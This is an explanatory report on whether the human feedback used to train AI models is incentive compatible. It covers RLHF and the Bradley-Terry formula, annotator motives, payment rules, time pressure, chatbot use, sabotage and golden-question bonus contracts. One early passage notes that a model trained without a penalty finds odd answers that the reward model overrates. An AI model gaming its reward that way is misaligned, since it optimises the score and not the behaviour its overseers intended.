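# Incentive Compatibility of Human Feedback for AI Training

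## What makes a way of collecting feedback incentive compatible?

AI companies train their systems partly on human judgments. After its initial training, a language model continues text in whatever way its training data makes likely, and developers use people's opinions of its answers to make it more helpful and less harmful. Many of these people are paid. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions workers, engaged through data platforms, who help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Other people give feedback by playing games whose moves serve as labels, pressing a thumbs-up button in a chat product, or sitting on panels that deliberate about how a model should behave.

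The rules for collecting feedback are incentive compatible when a participant does at least as well by reporting truthfully as by reporting anything else. The term comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for self-interested people who know things the rule-maker does not. This matters to developers because they see only the reports. A click on the left-hand answer looks the same to them whether the person spent ten minutes checking both answers or read neither.

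### From a click to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, people compare a model's outputs. Second, if several people judged the same output, the developer combines their verdicts. Third, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, on the verdicts so that it can score any possible output. Fourth, the developer adjusts the original model to produce higher-scoring outputs.

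The link between verdicts and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater chooses either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The training procedure adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten points to every answer's score changes none of the probabilities.

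*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) used this method to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and took three to five seconds to say which they preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts. In the last step, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Without that penalty, a model tends to find odd answers that the reward model overrates. A newer technique, direct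 preference optimization, doesn't use a separate reward model, but it starts from the same choices and the same formula, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) shows.

This approach does not model the motives of the reporter, meaning anyone who gives feedback, whether an annotator, a player, a user or a panel member. Christiano and colleagues did allow for noise, by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods for combining diverse preferences typically assume that feedback is honest. Rawat objects that feedback is "elicited through a mechanism, not passively observed".

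Random errors do less damage to a reward model than systematic ones. Suppose answer A should score two points higher than B, so that attentive people choose it 88% of the time. If 30% of all clicks are random, A's share falls to about 77%, and its fitted lead shrinks from 2 points to 1.2. A still ranks above B, and more data will make that ranking more certain. But if some annotators always choose the longer answer, or the one that flatters their party, their errors all favor the same kind of answer. The reward model then learns to score length or partisanship, and more data from the same people only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong scores.

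### What a reporter stands to gain

To predict what a reporter will do, it helps to write down what the reporter gets out of it:

utility = payment + influence + intrinsic motives − effort

Payment covers money, points in a game, and the prospect of further work. Influence is how much the reporter values the change the report makes to the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues base their whole analysis on influence. They define an annotator's utility as the average reward that the finished system earns by that annotator's own standards, and they leave out money.

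Checking carefully takes effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a study of annotators who check AI output, uses a simple model of this effort. An annotator puts in effort e at a cost of e²/2, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, and expects a bonus worth ρb for each unit. The annotator does best by adding effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings in, which happens at e = ρb. With no bonus, the annotator in this model makes no effort.

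Real annotators often do better than that because of the intrinsic term, which covers conscience, curiosity, enjoyment and a wish to help. But these motives do not always lead to truthful feedback. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites an old finding from survey research that people without an opinion will give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

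The four terms vary in size across elicitation formats. The table shows the usual pattern, but there are many exceptions.

| Format | Payment | Influence on the model | Intrinsic motives | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotation | Large; usually the reason for taking part | Small per comparison, larger in a small team | Modest | Large when answers are long or technical |
| Games | Points and rank in place of money | Small, and players may be unaware of it | Large: fun and competition | Small per move |
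| Product buttons | None | Tiny for one user, larger for an organised group | The main reason to click at all | Tiny for the click, large for checking the answer |
| Deliberative panels | A stipend at most, whatever members say | Large: few members and weighty questions | Large: civic duty, standing in the group | Large: hours of reading and talk |

Paid annotators can have more influence than one might expect. OpenAI's 40 contractors in 2022 handled 33,000 prompts, an average of more than 800 each. Ouyang and colleagues note that most comparisons went to a single contractor because of cost, so on those no one could outvote an annotator with an agenda. The data was protected partly because annotators had little idea how their clicks would enter the model. This protection may not last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic agents once they understand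 how the developer combines their reports.

By contrast, a developer can hardly discipline users who click feedback buttons in a product, because it does not employ them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers as infeasible for ordinary anonymous users. So if users click a thumbs-up button honestly, it has to be because of the other terms.

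### When truth is the best reply

A mechanism here is the rule that turns reports into payments, points or changes to the model. A report is truthful if it states the reporter's own judgment, even if that judgment is wrong.

What counts as a truthful report depends on the annotator's role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Annotators may extend the designers' views to cases the designers don't have time to judge, so a truthful report is an honest guess at what the designers would say. They may provide evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is correct or whether most people would find it offensive. Or they may exercise authority as a representative sample of the public that has a say in how the system behaves, in which case a truthful report is what they want themselves. An instruction to "choose the better answer" fits all three roles, so an annotator can give an untruthful report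 without knowing it. Coyne recommends that developers split the task into parts and decide which role annotators have in each.

Strategyproofness is the strongest guarantee a mechanism can offer. It means that telling the truth is at least as good for the reporter as any other report, whatever the other reporters do. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, describes the classic example, a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. With bids of 2, 6, 4 and 1, the bidder who offered 6 wins and pays 4. If the item is worth 6 to that bidder, a bid of 5 would have won at the same price, while a bid of 3 would have lost the chance to buy it for 4. Bidding 8 changes nothing unless somebody else bids 7, and then the winner pays 7 for an item worth 6. A bidder gains nothing by bidding lower than the item's value, because the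 bid affects only whether they win, not what they pay if they do. In an ordinary auction, where winners pay what they bid, everyone has a reason to bid low.

Voting is an example closer to AI training. If a developer puts two versions of a policy before a group and adopts whichever gets more votes, no member can gain by voting for the version they like less. Kleine Buening and colleagues define strategyproofness for RLHF in terms of averages, because honest people are not perfectly consistent. In their definition, truthful annotators choose with the Bradley-Terry probabilities that follow from their real values, and a method is strategyproof if no annotator can expect a better final model by choosing as if those values were different. They also define a weaker version that allows a small, bounded gain from misreporting.

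Many mechanisms offer only a weaker guarantee, a truthful equilibrium, in which truth is each reporter's best choice provided the others are truthful too. Two payment rules illustrate the difference. Suppose an annotator has read two answers, thinks A is better, and can earn ten cents. Under a matching rule, the annotator gets the money if a colleague gives the same verdict. Under an expert rule, the annotator gets it if an expert, who sees nobody's report, later picks the same answer. The annotator thinks there is an 80% chance that the expert will pick A.

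| Annotator's report | Matching rule, colleague reports A | Matching rule, colleague reports B | Expert rule, whatever the colleague reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (truthful) | 10 cents | 0 cents | 8 cents on average |
| B (untruthful) | 0 cents | 10 cents | 2 cents on average |

The expert rule makes truth the better report in every case, as long as annotators expect the expert to share their view more often than not. Under the matching rule, the better report depends on what the colleague does. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. At that rate, an annotator with an honest colleague can expect 7.3 cents for reporting the truth and 2.7 for reporting the opposite. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium, but so is a pact in which both annotators always click the left-hand answer, which pays the full ten cents without requiring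 them to read anything. Economists call such an outcome an uninformative equilibrium. Peer prediction, a family of rules that score a report by its statistical relation to other people's reports, was developed largely to avoid it. The matching rule also fails for annotators who know that their taste is unusual, because they expect honest colleagues to disagree with them and earn more by guessing what those colleagues will say.

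### The flat fee

Most of these difficulties disappear if pay does not depend on the report. Suppose an annotator receives 50 cents for each comparison, whatever the verdict, and values their time at $12 an hour, or 20 cents a minute. Reading both answers carefully takes two minutes and costs the annotator 40 cents' worth of time, while clicking at random takes six seconds and costs 2 cents' worth.

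| | Fee | Cost of time | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reading | 50 cents | 40 cents | 10 cents |
| Random clicking | 50 cents | 2 cents | 48 cents |

Random clicking comes out 38 cents ahead. Raising the fee to a dollar leaves careful annotators with 60 cents and random clickers with 98, so the difference is still 38 cents. A higher flat fee may attract better annotators or make them feel they owe the developer honest work, but it doesn't change that difference. Careful reading is the better choice only if it brings the annotator something else worth at least 38 cents. That could be a clear conscience, the satisfaction of improving the model, or a payment tied to the quality of the report, for instance through golden questions, which are tasks with known answers that the developer mixes in unannounced. A developer who dismisses careless annotators is in effect no longer paying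 a flat fee, because future work depends on how people answer.

The flat fee technically meets the definition of incentive compatibility, because an annotator who has already formed a view and doesn't want to steer the model loses nothing by reporting it truthfully. But the fee doesn't reward the annotator for forming a view in the first place. A useful standard for feedback therefore has to require that looking carefully and then reporting truthfully are together worth at least as much to the annotator as any alternative, including not looking.

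This matters more for comparisons that take longer. At the same value of time, the four seconds it took to compare two short clips cost the 2017 contractors little more than a cent, so clicking at random would have saved them almost nothing. Comparing two long answers about tax law or a faulty program takes much longer, so raters save more by skipping the work. As models improve, the differences between their answers take longer to find, and raters are more tempted not to look for them.

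### Three ways to lose the truth

Each term of the utility can pull a reporter away from a careful and truthful answer, and the resulting failures call for separate remedies.

Annotators paid a flat fee may not look at the work they are judging because looking takes effort, and paying for quality doesn't always fix this. The Stanford chapter describes research by the economist Jason Hartline and colleagues on classes in which students mark each other's work and earn points for accurate marking. Under one scoring rule, a student who gave every piece of work 80% would have earned an accuracy score of 96%, because the rule rewarded closeness to the right mark and most right marks were near 80%. Hartline and colleagues responded by designing rules that widen the gap in reward between marking diligently and giving everything the same mark, which is a better target than accuracy alone.

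After reading both responses, an annotator who prefers B may report A for the sake of pay, because the checker or the majority will probably choose A. Ouyang and colleagues chose their contractors partly by how often their answers on a trial task agreed with the researchers', so anyone who wanted the job had a reason to answer as a researcher would. Designers want this from annotators whose role is to extend the designers' judgment, but when annotators are supposed to represent the public, it replaces the public's views with a guess at the company's. Diligence doesn't prevent this, since a careful reader can predict the majority better than a careless one.

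Annotators may misreport their preferences to influence the model, even when no payment is at stake. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one annotator strongly disagrees with all the others and pretends to care a great deal about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody. This gives the annotator so much weight in the fitted scores that the final model can be almost arbitrarily bad for the group. Some training methods rule out such manipulation, but the same researchers prove that these methods can greatly reduce the model's quality. The question format also matters. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment (2026)* finds that RLHF is open to manipulation when annotators can adjust the probability of choosing each answer, and close to strategyproof when they can only choose one answer over the other.

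Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. A bonus for agreeing with colleagues gives people a reason to read what they are rating, but also a reason to hide unusual opinions. Removing the bonus removes both incentives. Even with the bonus in place, someone who wants to tilt a model's politics may be willing to give it up.

### Honest and wrong

Even if all of this is solved, and every reporter reads carefully and says what they think, the reports can still be poor, because incentive compatibility secures honesty but doesn't prevent honest mistakes.

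Some of the mistakes are predictable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists among the common errors in preference data that longer answers look more helpful and that people prefer fluent wrong answers. People's preferences also depend on what they believe an AI agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a study in which researchers changed people's preferences by changing these beliefs. Someone who believes an agent never makes mistakes may sensibly prefer that it take a risky shortcut. If the trained agent does make mistakes, that sincere preference has taught it to do something dangerous.

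Instructions can also distort annotators' honest judgment. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, OpenAI's model answered that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions had caused this, because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one can know, and the annotators had done so.

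Some ratings also have little or no real preference behind them. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of AI answers, for cases in which one person had rated near-identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Of 44 inconsistent ratings of exactly identical material, the researchers attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference and 14 to preferences that people had made up on the spot from whatever struck them at the time. In a second collection, on harmful requests, one annotator rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness, and rated the same request 0 when it was worded differently.

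Some of this may be inattention, which better incentives might fix. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. But they sorted the 44 cases by content, without knowing what the annotators had been doing at the time. Someone who moves the marker anywhere to get past "Hello" would leave the same record as someone who tried to rate it and found they had no opinion. A preference for a fluent falsehood can also have more than one cause. If the annotator didn't check the claim because it would take ten minutes, a bonus for accuracy may help. If they checked and still couldn't tell, they need expertise or a better question. A rating of "Hello" may have no true answer, in which case no payment could elicit one.

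## Do paid annotators report what they think?

Many of the people who rate answers for AI developers work for data companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruit contractors, hand out the tasks and check the results. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies, partly to make the model less sycophantic.

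Pay varies widely. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of US data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the nonprofit TechEquity, reports a median of $15 an hour. The researchers surveyed 160 workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and workers' own networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer, and the study's percentages describe the respondents better than the industry.

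The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, available in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Some write rubrics, detailed checklists of what a good answer must contain. Others grade the rubrics or use them to judge a chatbot's answers. Managers refer to the developer only as "the client", and workers often have to guess what their data is for. A worker who doesn't know the purpose can hardly tell whether to give their own opinion or guess the client's.

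### Racing the clock

Paying annotators per task rewards speed. One of the four journalists in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* was paid this way to label data in India, and found competing for assignments exhausting. *Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* notes that workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, earn nothing for tasks that the customer rejects. This discourages obviously bad answers, but a worker who expects a careless answer to be accepted still gains by hurrying.

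Hourly pay removes that gain but creates a reason to work slowly, so companies add timers. Contractors at Mercor install a program called Insightful, which records their working time to the second and may deduct minutes it classes as unproductive. Many projects also set an expected time for each task. If the company pays for no more than that time, the hourly wage becomes a piece rate. A rater at the vendor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they had five paid minutes to check a video that could last three hours. At $15 an hour, five minutes earns $1.25. A rater who takes ten minutes to check more carefully still earns $1.25, or $7.50 an hour.

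In the survey, 69% of respondents had to meet expected times, and more than half of those said the times were often too short for accurate work. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason. Skipping is honest, but it can leave the longest and hardest items to the annotators most willing to rush. Earlier, raters of Google's Bard chatbot told Fortune (2023) that an automatic system flagged them for taking too long, which Google disputed.

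Time pressure leads some annotators to work unpaid and others to cut corners. A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris turned off Insightful, the time-tracking software, while he read the instructions, and worked unpaid when a task overran, because he had seen colleagues disappear from a project after admitting that they needed longer. A retail specialist on another project had to write requests that a model would fail. As her time limit fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she turned Insightful off and asked chatbots to write the requests for her. A manager reading the time records would see both workers finishing on time, even though Chris did careful work and she outsourced hers. If the manager then uses those records to set the next limit, Chris's unpaid work will make that limit tighter for everyone.

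### Writing for the reviewer

Most projects have reviewers, often contractors themselves, who grade other workers' output against written guidelines. Workers can be removed from a project for low grades, so their pay depends on how a particular reviewer reads the guidelines.

Suppose a worker thinks answer B is better but estimates a 70% chance that a reviewer would read the guidelines as favoring A. Reviewers check one task in ten, and the worker expects a bad grade to cost $80 in lost future work.

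| Report | Chance of a review | Chance that the reviewer disagrees | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (truthful) | 10% | 70% | $5.60 |
| A (untruthful) | 10% | 30% | $2.40 |

Reporting A is worth $3.20 more. Even if a developer wants annotators to apply its judgment to new cases, this incentive helps only when the reviewer understands that judgment well. It fails when reviewers misread the guidelines or know less than the annotators they grade.

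A former worker on Outlier, a Scale AI platform, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without the worker's business expertise had marked their response down. Workers could appeal, but managers preferred to tell them to raise their average by doing more tasks. The same worker called the projects "subjective but they like to say it is objective". This is one side of a dispute, and the reviewer may have been right, but the survey suggests that uncertainty about standards is common. Only 14% of respondents found the standards for staying in the job completely clear, while 36% found them very unclear. About 31% had been suspended, usually without pay.

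When a cautious worker is unsure what the reviewer wants, the safest answer is the one that the fewest people would question. A worker who knew exactly what the reviewer wanted could see where it differed from their own view and decide whether to object. Customers have also given workers little opportunity to object. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) reports that customers have actively discouraged data workers from sharing their perspectives.

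The way annotators are selected can favor conventional answers before the work starts. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) recruited people with approval ratings of at least 95% from Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and tested their understanding with four questions on which earlier annotators had agreed strongly. Such questions are good at catching people who haven't understood the task, but they can't show whether someone will report an unusual view on a hard case. A high approval rating mostly shows that past customers were satisfied.

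Guidelines can also call for a rating from someone who has no opinion of the answer. Google used to encourage its raters to skip specialized answers they lacked the expertise to judge. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who follows the new rule is honest about those parts, but the developer may still take the rating to mean that a competent person has checked the answer.

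### Asking a chatbot instead

Workers can now also ask a chatbot for a judgment instead of forming their own. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two of the three said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted using it and supplied what appeared to be a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of the work. This contractor had "felt no joy in the work" and wanted "a little boost". Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes people as soon as it confirms a case.

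Reviewers on these projects look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI, and work submitted very quickly. They are not allowed to use detection software, which one of the documents calls unreliable, and they must not tell a worker what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide. This secrecy makes sense against cheats, but it gives honest workers another thing to guess at. Someone who writes fluently and works fast has a reason to slow down and write more clumsily, while the project's timer gives them a reason to hurry. The document does tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, which should protect some of these people.

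One of Cox's sources said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. That is an impression, and it covers only the people whom reviewers identified. The best-known percentage comes from *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid crowd workers for written answers, 44 had noticed chatbot use in their data. Because this 44% is a share of researchers, someone who found a single suspicious answer among a thousand would count the same as someone who found five hundred.

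The figure is uncertain even as a share of researchers. Most of the 44 who reported AI use by workers inferred it from an AI-like writing style or suspiciously fast completion, and only nine had workers who volunteered that they had used AI. Some of the other researchers may have missed it, since 60% of researchers with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing had seen it. But people who worry about the problem were probably more likely to take part, which would inflate the figure. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

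Velutharambath and colleagues cite two earlier studies of how many workers use language models. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30 to 40% of crowd workers relied on them to produce text. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 34% of participants on Prolific said they had used them for open-ended questions. The second figure is probably too low if some users did not admit it. Both studies concern writing, where a chatbot saves the most effort and leaves the most traces. Neither measures how often annotators paste two answers into a chatbot and click on the one it rates higher. Reviewers have little evidence of this except speed, because a click contains no writing to examine.

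How much an annotator's use of a chatbot matters depends on the question. About half of the 120 researchers who answered a question on acceptable use could think of cases where some AI help was fine, such as polishing language or looking up facts. An annotator who checks a date with a chatbot may give a better report. But if the developer wants to know which of two replies people find kinder, the chatbot's choice replaces the human judgment the developer is paying for. Researchers have begun to design scoring rules that give no credit for answers a chatbot could have supplied.

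### Random answers and deliberate sabotage

Carelessness is easier to measure, at least in academic projects. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers judged whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers excluded 23 of the 41 workers for inattention and poor work. They still had to pay all 41, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33.

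*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a larger test, in which 165 paid US participants each labelled 20 texts from one of several published studies. They agreed with the original human coders less often than language models did. But they disagreed with one another more on ambiguous texts than on clear ones. People clicking at random would disagree equally on both, so many of these workers must have been reading the texts. Their errors may be due as much to limited training as to low effort.

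Commercial projects have had similar trouble. Futurism describes internal Scale AI documents, obtained by the magazine Inc., about a program meant to supply Google with expert feedback. In 2023 and early 2024, contributors flooded the program with gibberish, false information and text written by GPT. Many of them still got paid, which is an extreme case of the flat-fee problem.

Some annotators read the answers and choose the wrong one on purpose. A fourth contractor who spoke to Cox had worked on models for various AI companies, and either chose at random without paying attention or picked the worst output to sabotage the training. This contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

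Annotators who deliberately choose the answer they like less distort the results twice as much as those who click at random. Suppose attentive annotators choose answer A over answer B 88% of the time. If 5% of annotators click at random, A's share falls to 86.1%. If the same 5% reverse their real preference, it falls to 84.2%. A keeps a clear majority in both cases. The danger is greater in specialized fields, where a handful of experts may supply most of the comparisons and few colleagues can outvote them.

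Cox's contractor is a single case and doesn't show how common such behavior is. A motive is easy to find. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. Yet resentment of the industry seems compatible with careful work, since the same researchers found workers who took pride in shaping AI outputs and complained that unclear metrics kept them from doing a good job.

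### Does higher pay buy better answers?

In the classic experiment, from *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts asked 611 workers on Mechanical Turk to put traffic-camera pictures in chronological order, and paid them nothing, 1 cent, 5 cents or 10 cents per set. Better-paid workers sorted more sets but were no more accurate. Mason and Watts explained this by anchoring. Workers who got 1 cent thought 5 would be fair, while those who got 10 thought 13 would be, so even the best paid felt slightly underpaid. In a second experiment, with word-search puzzles, paying per completed puzzle produced better work for less money than paying per word found.

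Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tied pay to quality. Mechanical Turk workers proofread a text containing planted typos for a base payment of 50 cents, and some could earn another dollar by finding enough of them. The bonus improved their work if it was large enough to notice, and the exact threshold for earning it mattered little. Bonuses didn't help on other tasks, including transcribing audio. The researchers concluded that bonuses help only when extra effort can improve the result. If so, a bonus could help with comparisons that depend on a checkable fact but would do little for those that depend on taste.

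Ho and colleagues also noticed that pay on Mechanical Turk is never entirely flat, because workers believe that customers may reject very poor work. This helps to connect the old experiments with today's projects, where a high wage gives people something to lose. Careful work is the better choice for a self-interested worker if

s < p × (w − w₀) × H

Here s is the value of the time saved by skimming a task, p is the chance that skimming it leads to removal, w is the hourly wage, w₀ is what the worker could earn elsewhere, and H is the hours of work remaining. Suppose skimming saves 20 minutes and carries a 2% risk of removal.

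| | Lawyer | Rater |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | $400 | $15 |
| Wage elsewhere | $200 | $14 |
| Hours still to come | 100 | 100 |
| Loss if removed | $20,000 | $100 |
| Expected loss from skimming | $400 | $2 |
| Value of 20 minutes | $67 | $4.67 |

The lawyer does better by reading carefully, while the rater does better by skimming. This doesn't depend on whether either of them feels grateful or fairly paid. But the lawyer avoids removal by satisfying the reviewer, so when the reviewer is wrong, a higher wage gives the lawyer more reason to agree.

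There is less evidence from real projects. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* also tested local students, who cost $68.75 per 100 examples. The students were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English. The sample was too small to rule out chance, and the students differed from the crowd workers in more than pay. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers, two of whom remarked that chatbot use is rarer when pay is fair, the task is meaningful or the allotted time is realistic.

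The threat of removal also means little to people who don't need the money, so any care they take has to come from interest in the task. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a survey of more than 5,000 platform data workers, about 73% of whom were "explorers", who work temporarily or occasionally, some of them as a pastime.

Even well-paid professionals have less to lose when projects are short. With 10 hours of work left instead of 100, the lawyer's expected loss from skimming falls from $400 to $40, less than the $67 that skimming saves. One worker Dzieza interviewed had been on her first Mercor project for two days when it stopped without warning.

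## Can checks and bonuses make careful work worthwhile?

The threat of removal motivates annotators only while they have future work to lose. A developer can also reward careful work directly, by checking part of it and paying a bonus if that part is good. This works even on the last day of a project, provided the check can distinguish careful work from careless work.

### A test and a bonus

Economists analyze such arrangements with the principal-agent model. A principal hires an agent whose effort it can't see, so it has to base the agent's pay on a noisy sign of that effort. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) apply this model to AI training in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. The developer, as the principal, first announces a base wage W, a bonus B and a test made up of golden questions. The annotator then chooses how carefully to work and receives the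 base wage, plus the bonus if they pass the test.

For an annotator who cares only about average earnings, the contract has to meet two constraints:

participation: W + P(pass if careful) × B − cost of care ≥ value of the best alternative job

incentive: P(pass if careful) × B − cost of care ≥ P(pass with less care) × B − cost of less care

The base wage appears only in the first constraint, because it works like a flat fee. Only the bonus rewards care.

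Suppose an annotator does 100 comparisons, ten of which are golden questions that look like the rest. Reading a comparison carefully costs 20 cents more in time than clicking at random, or $20 for the whole job. The annotator earns a bonus by getting at least nine of the golden questions right. An annotator who gets each one right with probability p earns the bonus with probability p¹⁰ + 10p⁹(1 − p).

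| Annotator | Right on each golden question | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reader | 95% | 91.4% |
| Random clicker | 50% | 1.1% |

Care raises the chance of passing by 90.3 percentage points, so the bonus must exceed $20 / 0.903, or about $22. At that level the careful reader earns just over $20 in bonus on average, which barely covers the time, so the base wage has to make the job attractive.

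A shorter test would cost more. With a single golden question, care raises the chance of passing by only 45 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $44. Careful readers earn $42 on average, and random clickers earn $22 without any effort. The developer could in theory avoid this expense by fining people who fail, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spot Check Equivalence* that pay can't fall below zero in most real applications. A developer that checks little therefore has to offer large rewards instead.

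The same problem arises if annotators compete for a prize. Xu and colleagues work through a contest between two annotators in which effort e costs e² and the annotator with the better score wins the whole prize. If the developer checks every task, a prize of about $7 gets each annotator to put in one unit of effort. If checking fewer tasks adds as much random variation to the scores as the quality of the work already has, the prize must rise to about $10.

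### Two kinds of carelessness

The random clicker is an extreme case. Liu, Cai and colleagues describe partial effort in two ways, using a number θ that runs from 0 for no care to 1 for full care. In the first, the annotator reads a share θ of the comparisons properly and flips a coin on the others. If a careful person would choose answer A with probability p, this annotator chooses it with probability

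θp + (1 − θ)/2

In the second, the annotator looks at everything but less sharply. The Bradley-Terry formula still applies, with every difference in score shrunk by the factor θ:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(r(A) − r(B))))

The two descriptions give similar results on close comparisons but differ widely on obvious ones. The table shows how often an annotator with θ = 0.5 picks the better answer.

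| Lead of the better answer | Full care | Half care, coin flips | Half care, blurred reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 88% | 69% | 73% |
| 9.2 points | 99.99% | 75% | 99% |

Most golden questions are the obvious kind. If all ten have a lead of 9.2 points, the half-careful coin flipper passes the nine-out-of-ten test only 24% of the time, but the blurred reader passes more than 99% of the time. A bonus based on such a test would stop people from skipping comparisons but not from skimming them. Liu, Cai and colleagues leave how real annotators behave to future work, although the value of their test depends heavily on it.

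### When a chatbot can pass the test

Contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their jobs for using AI. The option of using a chatbot changes how large a bonus is needed to make careful reading worthwhile. Suppose the chatbot costs nothing to use and gets each golden question right with probability 93%. An annotator who pastes every comparison into it then passes the test 84.8% of the time. Reading every comparison carefully adds only 6.6 percentage points, so the bonus must exceed $305, which is more than $3 per comparison for 20 cents' worth of care. If annotators can also read some comparisons and paste in the others, the required bonus rises to about $335, because the last few careful readings add the least to the chance of passing.

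As Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains, people who review AI output spend most of their effort on work that was already correct, so the pay needed to keep them alert rises steeply as the AI improves. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, published in March 2026, extends the argument. The developer supplies an AI assistant that proposes an answer, which is wrong with probability p. An annotator who makes effort e catches a wrong answer with probability q(e), so the final answer is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). If the developer pays R for each right answer, extra effort earns the annotator R × p × q′(e) per unit, where q′(e) is the rate at which effort raises the chance of catching a wrong answer. To keep that reward the same as p shrinks, the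 developer has to raise R in proportion to 1/p.

For example, suppose an annotator who puts in effort e catches errors with probability e, at a cost of e²/2 dollars per task. The developer wants an effort of 0.8, which costs the annotator 32 cents per task. The annotator chooses that effort when R × p = 0.8.

| AI error rate | Pay per right answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | $8 |
| 1% | $80 |
| 0.1% | $800 |

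More elaborate rules that depend only on whether answers are right, including those based on golden questions or total scores, also require pay that rises without limit as the AI improves. For annotators who care only about average earnings, the researchers prove that the necessary pay grows at least in proportion to log(1/p). At that rate, each tenfold improvement in the AI adds a fixed amount to the pay instead of multiplying it by ten.

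The proof, however, requires one fixed payment rule to sustain effort at every error rate. A developer that knows the error rate can tailor the rule to it. At an error rate of 1%, it could check a batch of 100 answers and pay $97.54 only if all of them are right. The annotator would again choose an effort of 0.8 and earn about $80 per batch on average, whereas paying $80 per right answer would cost nearly $8,000 for the same batch. But the developer has to know the right answers to all 100 tasks, and to about 1,000 once the error rate falls to 0.1%, so much of the expense moves from the bonus to the checking.

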